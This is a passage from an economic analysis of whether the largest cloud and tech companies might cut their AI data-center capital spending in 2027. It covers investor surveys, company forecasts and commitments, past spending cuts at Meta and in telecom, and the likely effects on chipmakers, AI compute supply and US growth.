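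According to 许 in *夏季或是撤退良机，美银Hartnett：Mag7资本开支若遭削减，更广泛回调或难以避免*, Hartnett thinks the survey has almost no direct value for predicting the market's direction, but it does show how much investors agree with each other and so what a contrarian might bet against.

One of the bank's rules is to sell shares when managers' cash falls to 4% of their assets or less. In the 20 cases when cash stood at 3.7% or lower, shares fell over the next one to three months, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. Low readings come in runs, so these cases amount to fewer than 20 separate tests. Rimmer reports in *Fund managers hold record low in cash as sentiment hits four-year high* that cash was 3.7% in November 2025 and a record low of 3.3% in December.

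The months that followed show that the rule can be right but unhelpful. The market reached a low in March 2026, as Hartnett had predicted, then recovered, and the Nasdaq set a record in October. Cash was below 4% in July, August, October and November, so the rule gave a sell signal both before the last part of the rally and after the decline.

The bank's Bull & Bear Indicator, which combines investors' holdings with flows into shares and bonds, has a similar timing problem. A reading above 8 is a signal to sell. The indicator stood at 9.7 in early August, its highest since 2021, and Hartnett advised investors to retreat from risky assets (李, in *美银牛熊指标创2021年来新高！Hartnett：坚持夏季撤退策略*). Technology shares began to fall about two months later.

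Hartnett sees no signal to buy yet. In the survey's history, the best times to buy technology shares came when managers held less than their benchmark, and in November they still held more.

The contrarian approach is of little use for capital spending at the moment. It works when opinion is lopsided, as when 71% ruled out a cut in August. A panel split 52% to 48%, or more evenly, offers no consensus to bet against.

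### Analysts' forecasts and prediction markets

Analysts at UBS expected growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

UBS's growth rate of 25% conflicts less with the managers' view than it seems to. It would take the five companies' spending from about $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, an average of $250 billion a quarter. The companies' own forecasts already allow for up to $250 billion in the last quarter of 2026. At UBS's rate, quarterly spending would therefore hardly rise during 2027, even though the total for the year would be much higher. With the group's spending nearly flat, one company could easily be cutting while another expands.

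A cut by one company might change the group's total spending only a little. If Oracle spent a third less in 2027 than it plans to spend this fiscal year, the total would be about $30 billion lower and would grow by about 21% instead of 25%.

Forecasts of this spending, including the companies' own, have tended to be too low. But UBS made its forecast for 2028 before the autumn sell-off, and that year is a long way off for an industry whose plans change every quarter.

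Other banks remained optimistic about shares in November. Morgan Stanley thought the AI spending boom could make 2027 a good year for taking risks, and Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% to 8,700 in twelve months, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Both forecasts are compatible with a spending cut at one company but would be hard to reconcile with cuts across the industry.

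A prediction market would come closer to an actual probability, because the price of a bet on an event gives a rough estimate of the event's chance. No public market seems to offer a bet on whether a hyperscaler will cut its capital spending. The price of insurance against an Oracle default is a poor substitute, because spending cuts would save Oracle cash and could make a default less likely.

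## What a spending cut would look like

In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending for the fiscal year ending in June 2027 from $175 billion to $170 billion. On the same earnings call, its finance chief, Amy Hood, forecast a company record of more than $50 billion for the last quarter of 2026 and faster growth in the first half of 2027, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. Microsoft's announcement was a cut only if the word covers lowering a forecast while spending continues to rise.

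### Three meanings of the word

Investors and reporters use "cut" for at least three different events:

- A company lowers its forecast for the current year.
- Its spending grows more slowly next year than it did this year.
- It spends less than it did the year before.

Microsoft did only the first. Platformonomics's totals imply that Microsoft spent about $118 billion in 2025, so $170 billion would still be an increase of about 44%.

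Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast to $170 billion because some contracts for GPU capacity from other firms had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). That spending will appear in next year's total instead. The previous reduction, from about $190 billion to $175 billion in July, came from a change in lease accounting. The forecast fell by $20 billion, or more than a tenth, in six months without any decision to build less.

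A spending cut matters to suppliers when a company decides to buy or build less than it had planned. Accounting changes and late deliveries do not count. By this definition, none of the four largest companies has cut its plans for 2026.

A lower quarterly figure is not enough to show a spending cut, because deliveries of expensive equipment are uneven and spending can dip for a quarter during a steep rise. Microsoft's capital spending fell from $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then reached $45.2 billion by the third quarter of that year.

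### The forecasts for 2026

Fitzgerald collected the four largest companies' forecasts as they changed over the year:

| Company | January ($ billion) | July ($ billion) | October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

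Oracle's financial year ends in May, so it doesn't fit in the table. It expects to spend $90–95 billion in the year to May 2027.

The four companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter. That subtraction is slightly off, because the $515 billion includes Amazon's finance leases and Amazon's forecast does not. Taking each company separately gives $208–228 billion:

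| Company | Spent by September ($ billion) | Left for October–December ($ billion) | July–September ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | about 44 | 75.9 |
| Alphabet | 132.0 | 63–73 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 85.8 | 49–59 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 118.1 | about 52 | 45.2 |
| Total | 511.6 | 208–228 | 207.4 |

The total would rise by at most 10% from the third quarter. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together would spend 25–40% more, while Amazon would spend about 42% less. A drop that large would look like a cut in a chart of quarterly figures, even though Amazon would only be meeting its forecast. If its spending doesn't fall that far, Amazon will exceed its forecast, as it did in 2025.

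### What the companies have said about 2027

Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Microsoft has said only that growth will speed up in the first half of the year.

These statements are weaker than they sound, because annual spending can rise in 2027 even if quarterly spending stays flat. If the four companies repeated their implied fourth-quarter spending in each quarter of 2027, they would spend $834–914 billion that year, 16–23% more than in 2026. Alphabet would spend at least 29% more, so it could keep its promise of a significant increase and still stop raising its quarterly spending in January. Amazon could not do the same, because four quarters at $44 billion would total less than its 2026 spending.

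Most forecasters already expect slower growth, the second meaning of a cut. Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for the four companies would be an increase of about 37%, after about 75% in 2026. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) gives analysts' average forecasts for all five companies as $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027, a rise of 27%. The analysts' 2026 average is well above the roughly $800 billion that the companies' own forecasts imply, perhaps because some analysts include more leases or expect the companies to spend more than they forecast.

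Analysts have badly underestimated the five companies' 2027 spending before. In September 2025 they expected $495 billion, less than half the current forecast.

None of the five companies seems to have announced a further reduction by early December, but some analysts had lowered their forecasts. Bloomberg Intelligence reduced its estimate of 2027–2030 capital spending by specialist AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%. The specialists face trouble with financing, permits and construction at the same time, and they have no income from a search engine or online shop to cover the delays.

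### What the companies have promised to buy

At the end of September, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four and a half times its capital spending for 2026. The contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Video rights are probably a very small part of the total. Alphabet's commitments for licensed content were only $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts.

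Alphabet also had $152 billion in obligations, including leases that had not begun. Rijo reports that data-center and energy leases made up $130.5 billion of that.

Not all of the $924 billion will become capital spending. It includes electricity, which is a running cost, and some chips for systems that Alphabet sells to other companies. The total also doesn't show how much Alphabet could cancel or what cancelling would cost. A supplier that wants to keep a large customer may let it postpone an order without a penalty.

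If half of the $924 billion is for equipment that Alphabet will use itself, and is due evenly over five years, Alphabet would owe about $92 billion a year. It now spends around $130 billion a year on servers and networking, so as a rough estimate it could cut those purchases by about 30% without breaking a contract. If the commitments fall mostly in the first two years, it could not cut them without breaking a contract.

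Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. In some of them, it promises to pay the bills if a building's tenants cannot. At the end of 2025, the most it could have owed under the power equipment guarantees was $5.7 billion. Tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, so Alphabet could face these bills just when it wanted to save money. It might receive buildings or equipment in return, but when it needed them least.

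The best comparable figure for the five companies together is still Moody's total of $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun at the end of 2025, including Alphabet's.

### How quickly they could stop

In July an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She replied that most of its spending now goes to CPUs and GPUs, which arrive relatively soon after an order. If demand changed, Microsoft would "just slow down" those purchases. She called the spending on land and buildings "quite flexible" too, because the company can change the timing of construction or wait to install servers in a finished building until it needs them.

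Her answer is persuasive about the order in which a company would cut. Chips are the largest cost and lose value fastest, so postponing their purchase saves the most. An empty building would still be useful years later. In its latest quarter, Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets, so halving those purchases would reduce the total by more than a third.

Alphabet's commitments are a reason to doubt that chip spending is this flexible across the industry. During a shortage, buyers have to sign multiyear contracts to guarantee their supply, which makes their spending less flexible. Hood's argument works best for a company that orders late and accepts the risk of not getting chips.

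The other parts of a building program are harder to stop:

| Commitment | What a company can do | What it still costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server orders | Stop placing new ones, postpone deliveries | Cancellation fees on firm orders |
| Half-built sites | Pause, or finish the building and leave it empty | Money already spent, security and upkeep |
| Signed leases | Find another tenant | Rent, often for 10 years or more |
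| Power contracts | Resell the electricity | Any loss if power prices have fallen |

Pausing work on a site that a company owns reduces its capital spending at once. If the company abandons the site, it has to subtract what it has already spent from its profit. A lease may never have counted as capital spending, in which case giving it up saves rent in later years without lowering the headline figure.

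Cash payments also lag behind decisions, because a company that stopped ordering today would still have to pay for equipment already delivered or on its way. Even a sharp cut might take one or two quarters to show in the purchases line of the cash flow statement, while suppliers would see it in their order books within weeks.

### Meta in 2022 and 2023

Meta made the clearest earlier cut among the five companies. In October 2022 it forecast capital spending of $34–39 billion for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. Investors were already unhappy about falling revenue and the cost of its virtual-reality projects.

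In February 2023, Meta lowered its capital spending forecast for the year to $30–33 billion. It canceled several data-center projects in favor of a cheaper design that could also run AI, and wrote off about $1.3 billion of data-center assets. Its shares rose by more than a fifth in a day. In July it lowered the forecast again, to $27–30 billion, but this time it partly blamed late projects and deliveries, much as Microsoft did in October 2026.

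Meta's capital spending fell from $32 billion in 2022 to about $28 billion in 2023. This was a cut in all three senses, because Meta had lowered its forecast, its spending growth had slowed, and its spending had fallen. By 2025, though, its yearly spending was about two and a half times the 2023 figure.

Meta's experience shows that a large company can cut spending quickly when its shareholders are angry, even if its founder controls most of the votes. But Meta had no cloud customers waiting for the capacity, and it cut only about $4 billion. The same percentage cut to its 2026 forecast would be about $17 billion.

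### Microsoft's canceled leases

In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data-center capacity in the United States. A month later, they reported that Microsoft had also abandoned projects totaling about 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. Many investors took this as a sign that the AI boom was ending.

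The reports were largely right about the leases, but Microsoft's total spending kept rising. TD Cowen also found that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity Microsoft gave up. OpenAI, which had relied on Microsoft for its computing, took its largest new projects to Oracle.

By October 2025, Microsoft was short of capacity. Hood said, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). The company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that financial year and nearly double its data-center footprint within two years. In the latest quarter, it had spent about $5 billion more than forecast.

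This episode is a reason not to treat canceled leases as proof of a spending cut. A company may drop one site because another has cheaper power or because a customer has moved. The episode also gave every other builder an example of what a company can lose by hesitating.

### The telecom collapse

American telecom companies made a much deeper cut, roughly halving their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. This quickly hurt the network-equipment maker Cisco, whose sales fell by about 30% in a single quarter in early 2001. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell. Two of the largest network owners, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002.

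Many telecom builders had borrowed heavily before they had enough customers, so they had to stop building when lenders stopped lending. Of the five companies, only Oracle is in a remotely similar position today. The specialist AI clouds resemble the telecom builders more closely, which is one reason Bloomberg Intelligence's 40% reduction for them is plausible.

On the July call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, when a boom in American railroad building ended in a financial panic. He concluded that a company needs many kinds of customers and "an efficient railroad".

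### What could cause a cut

Late equipment is the most likely reason for a lower forecast, because it has already caused one. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in November that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). One of those specialists, IREN, had just moved its target of $4 billion in annual revenue into 2027. More delays would reduce the companies' spending in the short run without weakening their demand for chips. Reporters could accurately call this a cut, but it would mean little for the long-run size of the build-out.

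Weak demand would be more serious. Spending on tokens has recently grown more slowly, according to Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited*. Apollo suspects that demand may be unlimited only when computing is almost free. Usage looked much stronger at Google, which reported on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Spending can slow while usage grows if the price of a token is falling. Customer spending is the more important measure because the companies have to recoup their investment from it.

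Demand could also weaken in the older businesses that pay for the data centers. Google's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and sales in Amazon's own online stores rose only 2%, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The timing of the Prime Day sale explains part of Amazon's slowdown.

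Higher borrowing costs would affect Oracle first, since it already pays far more to borrow than Microsoft does, but they could eventually affect the others too. Apollo's *Hyperscaler Credit Rests on One Consensus Assumption* argues that lenders are relying on the companies' operating cash flow to rise from $600 billion a year to $2 trillion. To reach that in five years, it would have to grow about 27% a year, compared with about 19% over the past year. Another Apollo note, *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, puts expected capital spending at roughly $2 trillion by 2030. If both forecasts are right and refer to the same year, the companies will have almost nothing left after that spending. If cash flow falls short, they will have to borrow far more or build less.

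Pressure from shareholders has had little effect so far. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised its forecast in July even as its free cash flow turned negative, and that its shares dipped. In October it kept the higher forecast, and a record fall in its shares wiped out almost $500 billion of market value. Alphabet's founders, like Meta's, control most votes through special shares. Shareholders have more influence over Amazon and Microsoft, but Meta's cut in spending in 2023 shows that even a founder with a majority of votes may respond to shareholders.

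### Limits on building and on AI itself

Local opposition could stop construction even where the company, its customers and its lenders all want to continue, because more spending cannot quickly make up for a refused permit or grid connection. In response to a backlash from politicians and residents, technology companies have begun to promise more openness and more money for places that accept data centers. Amazon pledged over $1 billion to such communities over five years, D'Innocenzio reports. That is about 0.1% of what it would spend on capital over those years at its 2026 rate, too little to hold back construction.

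The effect of a cut would depend heavily on Texas, which has roughly 100 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity, more than Virginia and Utah combined, according to Apollo's *The Data Center Boom Is a Texas Story*. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, building all of it would cost about $3 trillion, or more than three years of the five companies' current spending. Developers will drop many of these projects even if the boom continues, so a list of canceled sites is poor evidence of a spending cut.

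Limits on AI development are harder to assess. Fitzgerald predicts $1 trillion for 2027 unless there is "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule like that would delay some training, but cloud companies could use the same chips to run existing models for customers, which already brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue. A long ban on training larger models would do more damage, because the hope of better models is a large reason companies are building so far ahead of demand.

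### Why the companies would hesitate

The strongest reason to keep building is that a company which stops may lose customers for years, because moving data and software back from another cloud takes a lot of work. While computing is scarce, a company that spends less also gives up sales, and its rivals can take over its chips, sites and customers, as they did in 2025.

Executives also risk more by building too little than by building too much. They may miss a change in technology altogether if they build too little, whereas after overbuilding they can slow down and use the extra capacity later, with a few years of poor returns. This reasoning is sensible for each company, but because all of them are following it, the industry could end up with too many data centers.

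The contracts in a cloud company's backlog also limit how far it can cut spending, because they oblige the company to provide the computing as well as the customer to pay for it. Oracle can't cut deeply without risking a breach of the contracts whose revenue is supposed to repay its debts, unless the customers want to postpone.

These reasons apply less to Meta, which has few outside customers to lose and has cut spending before. It also has a direct use for the savings because its operating profit is falling. Oracle is under more financial pressure to cut than any of the others, but it is also the least free to do so.

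### Chip makers and builders

Nvidia would probably suffer most from a cut. It took in $48.7 billion from hyperscalers in its quarter to July, equal to 26.8 cents of every dollar the five companies spent on property and equipment (Chen, 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia than it did*). Three quarters earlier, the figure was 33.2 cents. Higher memory prices and the five companies' own chips may both have contributed to the decline.

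At 26.8 cents per dollar, the latest $230.4 billion of purchases would bring Nvidia about $62 billion. Suppose the companies then reduced their spending by 20%, or $46 billion a quarter:

- If they cut everything equally, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion a quarter.
- If they followed Hood's approach and cut only computing equipment, their equipment purchases would fall by about a third, and Nvidia would lose about $21 billion.

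Makers of memory and networking equipment would face the same problem. Memory prices would probably fall too, so producers would also earn less on the memory they still sold, but PCs and ordinary servers would become cheaper. Nvidia has some protection while its chips are scarce, because it could sell part of a canceled order to another buyer.

A cut would affect builders later than chipmakers. The tech companies have reasons to finish the sites they have started and would cut new ones first, so electricians and construction firms might stay busy for a year or more after chip orders fell. Turbine and transformer makers have long queues of customers, so a cut could take even longer to affect them.

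### The supply of computing power for AI developers

AI developers would not necessarily get less computing power. Each dollar has recently bought about 45% more of it every year, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that continued and the companies spent 20% less, they would still add more computing power than the year before:

0.80 × 1.45 = 1.16

The amount Big Tech companies add each year would shrink only if their spending fell by more than about 31%. Even then, the total in use would keep growing as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones. The threshold may be lower now that memory is more expensive.

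Still, an increase of 16% would be a severe shock to developers who are used to a doubling about every nine months. Developers with signed contracts, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would get capacity first, and smaller ones would compete for the rest. But if weak demand had caused the cut, capacity would be plentiful, and smaller developers might pay less for it than before.

### American growth

A cut would reduce US economic growth by less than its size suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. When a company imports a $40,000 chip, investment rises by $40,000, but so do imports, and the two cancel out.

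As a rough guide, suppose American producers supply a fifth of the value of computing equipment and nine tenths of the value of buildings. With the usual split of 65% and 35%, the domestic share of the spending is:

0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.445

About 45 cents of each dollar would then count towards GDP. Whatever the companies build in other countries lowers the true share, and whatever profit Nvidia and other American designers earn on imported chips raises it.

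| Five companies' spending | Change ($ billion) | As a share of GDP | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: from $416 billion to about $800 billion | +384 | +1.2% | +0.5% |
| 2027: up 25% | +200 | +0.6% | +0.3% |
| 2027: unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027: down 20% | −160 | −0.5% | −0.2% |
| 2027: down 50% | −400 | −1.2% | −0.5% |

Growth depends on the change in spending, so the economy would lose a source of growth even if the companies kept their spending flat. On these assumptions, their spending adds about half a percentage point to growth in 2026. In 2027 it would add nothing if it stayed the same, and would subtract about half a point if it fell by half.

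The effect on American output also depends on what the companies cut. If they took the whole 20% from equipment, output would fall by only about 0.1% of GDP, and factories in Asia would bear most of the loss. If they took it from buildings, output would fall by about 0.4% of GDP.

Apollo's Slok is more worried, arguing that an investment boom can reverse as fast as it grew, according to 鲍 in *Apollo首席经济学家：AI烧钱速度创历史之最，警惕“次贷危机式”逆转冲击*. He expects data-center investment to rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027, compared with 2.2 points for housing before 2005 and 0.4 for telecom in the late 1990s. The telecom bust led to the mildest American recession since the Second World War, and the housing bust led to a very severe one.

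The AI boom is comparable in size to the housing boom, but home builders used mostly American labor and materials, and when house prices fell, the losses reached millions of households and the banks that had lent to them. The first losses from a data-center bust would fall on shareholders of some very profitable companies and lenders to some weaker ones.

A fall in share prices could still hurt the economy more than the spending cut itself. Economists often assume that households spend about three cents less a year for every dollar of wealth they lose. At that rate, if technology shares owned by Americans lost $5 trillion in value, consumer spending would drop by about $150 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. That is roughly twice the direct effect of a 20% cut in the companies' spending.
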